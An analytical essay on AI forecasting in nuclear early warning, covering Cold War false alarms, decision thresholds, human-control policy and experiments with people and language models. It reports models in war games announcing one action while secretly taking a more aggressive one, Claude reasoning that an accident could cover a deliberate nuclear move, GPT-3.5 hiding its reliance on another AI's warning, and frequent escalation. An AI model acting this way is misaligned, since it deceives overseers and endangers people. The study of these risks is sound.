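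A forecast is also harder to prove false than a report of a missile. The alarm of October 1979 ended when the predicted time of impact passed. But a forecast that gives a 30 percent chance of attack is not wrong if nothing happens, because it also gives a 70 percent chance of no attack. The next morning, the system can issue a new forecast for the following two days.

Moving forces to deter a forecast attack makes it even harder to judge whether the forecast was right. If no attack comes, the adversary may never have planned one, or the move may have deterred it. Officers could come to trust a system that had been wrong every time, and engineers trying to improve the system would not know which forecasts to count as mistakes.

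### Checking an AI summary

In June 1980, officers could check the warning from NORAD's computer against data from the satellites and radars. An AI system's summary of intelligence from several sources may be harder to check. If the system has used the satellite images and the intercepted messages, neither gives an independent check on its conclusion. An officer who checks the original sources might discover that the system invented a report, but would find it harder to spot a bad inference from accurate reports.

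An AI system's errors may also be more believable. The faulty circuit of 1980 produced absurd numbers that differed between command posts, while an AI system may generate a coherent argument for a false conclusion and send the same text to everyone.

When Podvig reconstructed the June alarms, he imagined the officers looking at an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a display of numbers. He wrote that calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not really know how the system had produced the assessment.

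Even so, Podvig doubts that AI changes the basic problem. Computers have long processed information for nuclear decisions, and he thinks AI may differ from them only in degree. In his view, the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology. SAC's old instruction to act on any indication of attack supports his view, because a controller following it would act on a warning from either a faulty circuit or a language model.

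A difference of degree can still matter a great deal if it removes the safeguard that worked in earlier false alarms, which was a quick check. NORAD could establish within minutes that no missiles were in the air, but there is no comparably fast way to confirm that a foreign government has no plan to attack in the coming days.

### When the adversary keeps score too

The adversary may have its own system for detecting signs of attack. In May 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, named from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, to uncover secret Western preparations for a first strike. Brian Morra, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the KGB had in effect already concluded that the West was likely to strike first, and that it told its officers to find facts supporting that conclusion.

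RYaN also had a computer model. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. A low enough score meant the United States might be tempted to attack. The model was crude by today's standards, but it too turned uncertain information into a judgment about an adversary's likely behavior.

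Protective moves were among the signs of an attack that RYaN tracked. In November 1983, Moscow asked KGB stations about raised alert levels at American bases. If the stations had reported a real alert, it would have counted as a sign of an attack even if the Americans had ordered it out of fear.

Morra writes that the Kremlin also thought other events of 1983 fit the RYaN pattern, including flights by US Navy fighters over Soviet military sites in the Kuril Islands that April. He cites no Soviet documents for this, and Miles's work in Eastern European archives suggests that Soviet leaders were calmer. The flights had a clearer effect on Soviet air defenses, as units in the Far East stayed on high alert through the summer and some officers lost their jobs for failing to respond.

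On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Morra reports that American intelligence agencies eventually blamed the shootdown on the months of alert, officers' fear of punishment and confusion about the aircraft's identity. The alert made a navigation error deadly, though it did not start a war. AI forecasts that kept forces on alert for a whole summer could create the same danger.

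Two countries' forecasting systems could also reinforce each other's errors. Suppose country A's system puts the chance of an attack by country B at 30 percent, and A disperses its aircraft. B's system treats the dispersal as a sign of attack, so B prepares its missiles. A's system detects the preparations and raises its forecast to 50 percent. To A's officers, this seems to be confirmation from a separate sensor, but B was reacting to A's dispersal.

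Evidence that appears after A moves therefore cannot confirm the warning that prompted the move, unless B would probably have done the same thing anyway. To judge this, A's system would at least need to know what A's own forces were doing and when they had started. RYaN's slowness gave some protection against this loop. KGB officers had to notice something, write a report and send it to Moscow, and two automated systems could go through several rounds of action and reaction in that time.

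### How AI could prevent false alarms

AI could also remove many of the errors that put forces on alert. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect odd readings that point to a faulty sensor.

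These tools would have been useful in 1979 and 1980. Better classification might have identified the false track of October 1979, and faster tracking might have shown sooner where the Soviet missiles of March 1980 were heading. A program that checked for equipment faults should have caught the stray 2s of June 1980, although when the error recurred, NORAD's software check did not identify it immediately.

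Missile detection is a good task for machine learning because there are plenty of examples to learn from, including the events behind NORAD's many routine conferences. No superpower has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so a system that forecasts one has to generalize from other wars, exercises and crises. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to determine whether the launch is a threat.

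Agahi also gives a recent example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. US forces used AI to find targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Choosing a target is a different task from interpreting a warning, but in both, faster analysis is only useful if officers use some of the time saved to check the intelligence.

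VanHerck's argument about time is the best reason for optimism. An officer with two days' warning can usually wait several hours at little risk, unlike one with three minutes. In October 1973 the Politburo had hours to consider the American alert, and it decided not to respond. Earlier warning should therefore make commanders more patient, as long as their procedures don't push them to use the extra time to move forces.

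### A forecast of 30 percent

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are in a dispute over an island. One has an AI system that reads satellite images, intercepted messages, shipping records and news. The system estimates a 30 percent chance of an attack on the country's airbases within two days, based on fuel convoys heading for two enemy airfields, canceled leave and an increase in coded radio traffic. A commander with 60 aircraft on two bases is considering whether to disperse the aircraft to civilian airports.

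The Joint Chiefs' rule of June 1980 was that sensors must confirm a computer's warning before forces move. A sensor cannot detect an attack that has not started, so applying the rule strictly would keep the aircraft where they were until an attack was on its way, which would waste the two days. For a forecast, a more useful version of the rule would require evidence of something an attacker would probably do and a frightened defender probably would not. The evidence should also come from a source the AI system has not already used.

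The decision to disperse depends on both the forecast and the chance that dispersal provokes a dangerous reaction. Suppose losing the aircraft counts as a loss of 100, a dangerous reaction as 1,000, and dispersal itself as 0.5. If dispersing when no attack is coming has a 1 in 50 chance of provoking such a reaction, the commander should disperse when the chance of attack is above about 17 percent. If that chance is 1 in 20, the threshold is about 34 percent. The forecast falls between the two thresholds, and nobody can measure the chance of a reaction precisely enough to tell which one applies.

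The commander also has little reason to trust the figure of 30 percent. Testing it would require collecting many such forecasts and checking whether attacks followed about 30 percent of them, but nuclear-armed countries attack each other too rarely for that. Engineers could score the system's forecasts of more common events, such as exercises and troop movements, which would give at least some indication of whether its probabilities tend to be too high.

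Suppose the commander can check the warning before dispersing, using a satellite that can photograph the enemy airfields within six hours. If an attack is equally likely at any time in the two days, waiting loses an eighth of what dispersal could save, for an expected loss of 3.75 (0.3 × ⅛ × 100). If the photograph reliably exposes a false warning, waiting also avoids an expected loss of about 14 (0.7 × 20.5), even at the lower chance of a dangerous reaction. Waiting would still be slightly better if the photograph exposed only half of all false warnings and missed one real attack in ten.

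The table shows how different findings should change the forecast if we take the 30 percent at face value. The percentages in the middle columns are made up.

| New evidence | How often it precedes an attack | How often it occurs when no attack is planned | New chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI system agrees after reading the same reports | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| More fuel trucks at the airfields | 90% | 60% | 39% |
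| Bombs loaded on strike aircraft | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| No bombs loaded on strike aircraft | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The second AI system adds almost nothing, because it would probably make the same mistake from the same reports. The fuel trucks add a little, but a government preparing to defend itself would need fuel too. Loaded bombs come closest to confirmation, and their absence brings the chance of attack below both thresholds.

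Even loaded bombs could be a misleading sign of a planned attack. Soviet air units armed their aircraft in November 1983, possibly because they feared a NATO attack. If a government that only feared an attack would load bombs 40 percent of the time, finding loaded bombs would raise the forecast probability of an attack only to about 46 percent. An intercepted order to attack at a set hour would be much better evidence, if the AI system had not already used it in its warning and analysts had good reason to think it was genuine.

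While waiting for the photograph, the commander could recall crews, prepare the civilian airports and have the government telephone the other side. These steps would speed up a later dispersal without putting 60 aircraft in the air. If the photograph showed no bombs, the aircraft would stay where they were and the satellite would take another photograph. If it showed bombs, the commander could disperse the aircraft for a fixed period and have the government announce the move as a precaution.

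### Do promises of human control cover precautions?

The main commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to use them. In the US, the defense authorization act for 2025 declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to employ nuclear weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). That section does not mention alerts, dispersals or the evidence that should come before them.

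The same section supports using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorization under human control. A commander who dispersed bombers because of an AI forecast would not violate the provision. A system that sent the alert to the bases automatically apparently would not violate it either, as long as it did not compromise the safeguards on the weapons.

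President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the same principle in Lima in November 2024, according to Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024). Their statement covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it also leaves out precautions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. That subject could include warning software, but resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

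Congress may soon go further on launch decisions. A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), but the Senate's was still a committee draft.

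The Senate draft would also require human judgment and responsibility over the use of force, but that requirement may not cover moving aircraft to another airport. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human launch authority from "a broad political principle" into operational safeguards. Such agreements would be worthwhile, but they would not be enough to control precautionary moves. People ordered both bomber engine starts in June 1980, so neither would have broken a promise of human control. The Joint Chiefs' orders later that month were more useful because they specified the evidence commanders needed before moving forces.

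A government could adopt a similar rule for AI today, without a treaty, by barring visible moves of nuclear-capable forces based on an AI assessment alone. An international promise would be harder to verify, because no country can see what evidence another country's commander relied on. But two governments could agree to explain large dispersals through their hotline, and each could check whether the other did.

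One provision in the Senate draft could help with precautions: a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NORAD had no such record of its computer errors before June 1980. If the repository covered warning and planning software, officers deciding whether to move aircraft because of a forecast would have some record of how often the software's forecasts had been wrong.

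## How do people and language models act on uncertain AI assessments in experiments?

One small experiment suggests that a record of past failures would change how officers treat an AI system's next warning. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarizes an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people faced five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they read 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that Tao had rigged but presented as the output of a language model trained on military data.

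After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent chose to strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those who had no AI. A third group had earlier seen the AI badly overestimate the danger of a low-risk crisis, and 9.1 percent of them chose to strike.

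The groups were small (the percentages fit 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44), so the AI's true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 41 percentage points. About two thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Nobody got the same advice from a human analyst, so people might have followed equally confident advice from any source.

Tao recognized that an officer who believed a false AI warning might put forces on alert and alarm the other side. But participants could only strike or hold back, so the experiment probably did not measure most of the effect on precautions. People tended to strike once their own estimate of the chance of a launch reached about 61 percent. In the dispersal example above, the commander should move the aircraft once that estimate reaches 17 or 34 percent, depending on the risk of a dangerous reaction. A false warning that raised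 the estimate from 10 to 40 percent could easily lead a commander to send 60 aircraft to civilian airports, even though it would not lead a participant in the experiment to strike.

### People who get AI advice

Much larger experiments have tested a simpler judgment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually got advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still in training.

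The better description made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their background in AI mattered more. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background, about 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Willingness to follow AI advice therefore seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot.

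Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages seem to be out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

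The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets were relying on the description. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but it would make officers more likely to move forces on the advice of a system whose developers had oversold it.

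Officers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct assessment. In 1988 the computer aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

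Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." The task was also very different from a crisis, because participants only labeled aircraft and could not raise readiness or open fire.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used more experienced participants, with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams advising the US president during an imaginary standoff with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, which the briefing described to some of them as highly accurate and to others as less accurate. The description made no significant difference to their choices. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. Their choices did depend on whether China was trying to escalate.

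The experts therefore paid more attention to the rival's behavior than to the machine's stated accuracy. But the stated accuracy was for a weapon, and people may think differently about a warning.

This game did include steps like mobilization. When Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, all three models increased defense production more often than the experts did, and GPT-3.5 also called up reserves or started a draft more often. These steps are the closest the study comes to precautions, but the teams chose them after a deadly incident, when they no longer had an uncertain warning to judge.

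The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Their choices did not change significantly even when the instructions described them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths." If a commander asks one model to play a whole staff, agreement among the simulated advisers should count as one opinion.

### Newer language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the fullest test of more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an action, then privately chose a possibly different one from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

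At least one side used nuclear signaling in every game, and both did in 95 percent of games. Payne counts alerts, posturing and demonstrations as signaling, so an alert to protect bombers would count the same as one to frighten the enemy. The result shows that models readily make nuclear moves of some kind during a crisis, but not how often they were protecting their forces or whether they moved before they were sure of an attack.

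GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. A warning that an attack will come within two days also sets a deadline, so a model that seems cautious without time pressure might recommend much greater escalation after such a warning.

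Models choose much less violent actions when they answer single questions instead of playing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. About half of the scenarios concerned how far to escalate a crisis. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of escalation answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

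The models also gave inconsistent answers, which an officer who asked a question only once could not detect. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The benchmark had no option to raise readiness without making a threat, and none to ask for more information. In a small rerun that added "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics tested, their alternatives tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as holding a fallback in reserve. Some models might therefore prepare quietly if a test allowed it.

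An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five older models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five escalated at first and tended toward arms races, which occasionally led to the use of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say whether newer models escalate less, because the three tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Payne's games suggest that they do not, while the low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark suggests some restraint.

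None of this work on newer models tested a false warning from another AI system. Tao gave one to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same rigged crisis as for the human participants. Without the AI's advice, neither model struck in ten attempts. With it, GPT-3.5 struck nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation described the indicators as alarming without mentioning the AI's warning. An officer who read that explanation might think a second system had found separate evidence of an attack.

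### How rivals respond

Most of these experiments had no rival that could respond. Tao's participants read fixed scenarios, and China's behavior in the Taiwan game followed a script. Payne's games are much better in this respect because each side had to interpret what the other had done.

Opponents stepped back after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had an observable response. This figure cannot be used to estimate *r*, the average number of steps that each step provokes, because an opponent that did not step back may have stayed where it was. Other factors also pushed each model to escalate, and without knowing how often opponents stepped back after ordinary military moves, we cannot tell how much difference the nuclear ones made.

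Payne added random accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. These happened in 86 percent of games. The rival saw the action but did not know it was unintended. Precautionary alerts are similar, because one side knows something reassuring that the other cannot see. The models did not always try to clear up the misunderstanding, and sometimes planned to exploit it. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

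Seventy percent of Claude's middle-level actions on the escalation scale were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that learned this would have good reason to doubt any claim by Claude that a move was only a precaution.

Models can sometimes recognize that alerts may be misread, but this doesn't guarantee that they will act with restraint. In a game about fear of a first strike, Claude suggested that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning," and it de-escalated. In another game, it noticed a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway.

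*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports that language models assessing the American military build-up on 27 February, just before the war with Iran, mostly thought the situation was moving toward open conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote of the deployment, "This is not merely signaling." It was right, but a model that treated every large deployment as preparation for war would also have been right. A fair test would include build-ups that ended peacefully, especially ones that a government had ordered out of fear.

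Two other studies are relevant but do not answer the question. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game that language models play against each other. The game includes an early-warning signal, but it did not go off in any recorded match. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) is a survey experiment in which one version of the scenario has Russia threaten an automatic nuclear launch if its sensors detect NATO strike aircraft deploying. Because the scenario specifies the machine's reaction in advance, the survey cannot show how a Russian officer would interpret the aircraft.

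### From games to real crises

The low-stakes survey setting could bias the results in either direction. Someone who might start a real war would probably read the indicators more carefully than someone taking a survey. But Tao points out that real officers would be under more stress, might have thousands of indicators to check instead of 25, and could have years of good experience with a system instead of four rounds. These differences could make them trust the system more.

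Results also depend on which actions the game offers. If it offers nothing between inaction and violence, a person who wants to prepare quietly has to choose one of the two. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) includes publicly arming nuclear weapons in its scale of actions, but the model decided only the final round, when the weapons were already armed. The study therefore measured only whether models would strike a defenseless opponent.

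The study is still good evidence that prompts easily steer models. When nothing in the scenario required a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 struck in 40 percent of runs. It struck in 93 percent when instructed to reason in English and 37 percent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Because some models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, the study presented the choice as a move in a game. A model's behavior in such a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would tell a real commander.

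Prompts can also make models more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and its posturing by more than 40 percent. Giving it advice that included a reminder that adversaries might misinterpret its actions cut the score by only 8 percent.

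Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That conclusion is too strong for attack warnings, because their scoring treats restraint as good regardless of the danger. A model that never dispersed its aircraft would score very well, but it would leave them exposed in a real attack. The study shows that users can make a model more cautious, but not how cautious it should be.

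Procedure may be the biggest difference between these experiments and real crises. In June 1980, officers doubted the false missile counts almost at once, but SAC crews still boarded their aircraft and started the engines because of a standing instruction. An experiment that asked those officers whether they believed the warning would not have captured that reason. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that an organization's rules could require people to trust an AI system more than it deserves.

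Procedures can also protect against errors. A good checklist might have made Tao's participants recheck the indicators before they struck. But Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defense missiles killed three people, partly because of an error in an automated aid and partly because it was established practice to leave the system in its automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which also examines air defense incidents, warns that overreliance on automation can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Experience alone therefore does not make the findings about untrained participants irrelevant.

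### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives one side an uncertain AI warning and lets it take precautions while a rival watches. An experiment could do this with two teams in separate rooms, each leading one of two nuclear-armed countries in a dispute. Team A would get an AI assessment of the chance that Team B will attack within two days. In about one game in five, Team B would have secret orders to prepare an attack. Team A would know that Team B might have these orders, but not whether it did.

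Team A could wait, ask for a satellite photograph, telephone Team B or strike. It could also take hidden precautions, such as recalling crews and preparing civilian airports, or visible ones, such as dispersing aircraft and launching an airborne command post. Team B would see only the visible steps, and would then have the same choices. In a few games, Team B would also discover a hidden step, which would test whether the secrecy made it more suspicious.

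Players would have to be penalized for both kinds of mistake, preferably by losing real money. Players penalized only for war would learn never to move their aircraft, while those penalized only for leaving aircraft parked would disperse them every time.

The researchers would record when each team first took a precaution, whether it had checked the warning by then, and how likely it thought an attack was before and after each move. They could change one feature at a time:

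| What differs between games | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The warning gives a 30 or a 70 percent chance of attack | Whether stated confidence leads to earlier or larger precautions |
| The same warning comes from an AI system or a human analyst | Whether people give AI advice special weight |
| Team A has or has not seen the system fail | Whether Tao's result also holds for precautions |
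| Team B's satellites detect the dispersal or miss it | How much a visible precaution raises the risk of a counter-alert or an attack |
| Team A's rules do or do not require outside evidence before a visible move | Whether such a rule prevents false alerts, and what it costs in a real attack |

The satellite comparison is the most important. Teams would be more likely to disperse their aircraft in tense games, so simply counting what happened after dispersals would mix their effects with those of the tension. If chance decides whether Team B sees the aircraft leave, the two groups of games should otherwise be alike, and any difference in Team B's response would come from seeing them leave.

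To have a good chance of detecting an increase in counter-alerts from 20 to 40 percent, the researchers would need about 80 games in each group, counting only games in which Team A dispersed. The 48 expert teams in the Taiwan study would be enough for only 24 games. The researchers could more easily test Team B's side separately, by showing about 160 individual officers the same crisis with or without a scripted dispersal. They could then run smaller full games to see whether the exchange continues. Experienced players are available for such work. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games in 2023 whose players had at least ten years in national security, although those games varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI.

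Models could play the same game separately, as GPT-4 did alongside a human committee in *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024). Each model should play every version many times, because a single run provides little evidence. Some games should also pair a human team with an AI adviser, since armed forces are most likely to use these systems that way.

Even a large experiment could not measure very small risks. If 150 visible precautions led to no attack by the other side, the researchers could be 95 percent confident only that the chance of an attack after each precaution was below about 1 in 50, and only for similar players in a similar game. Showing that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 games with no attack. Language models could easily play that many, but the result would apply to a real rival only if its officers reacted as the models did.
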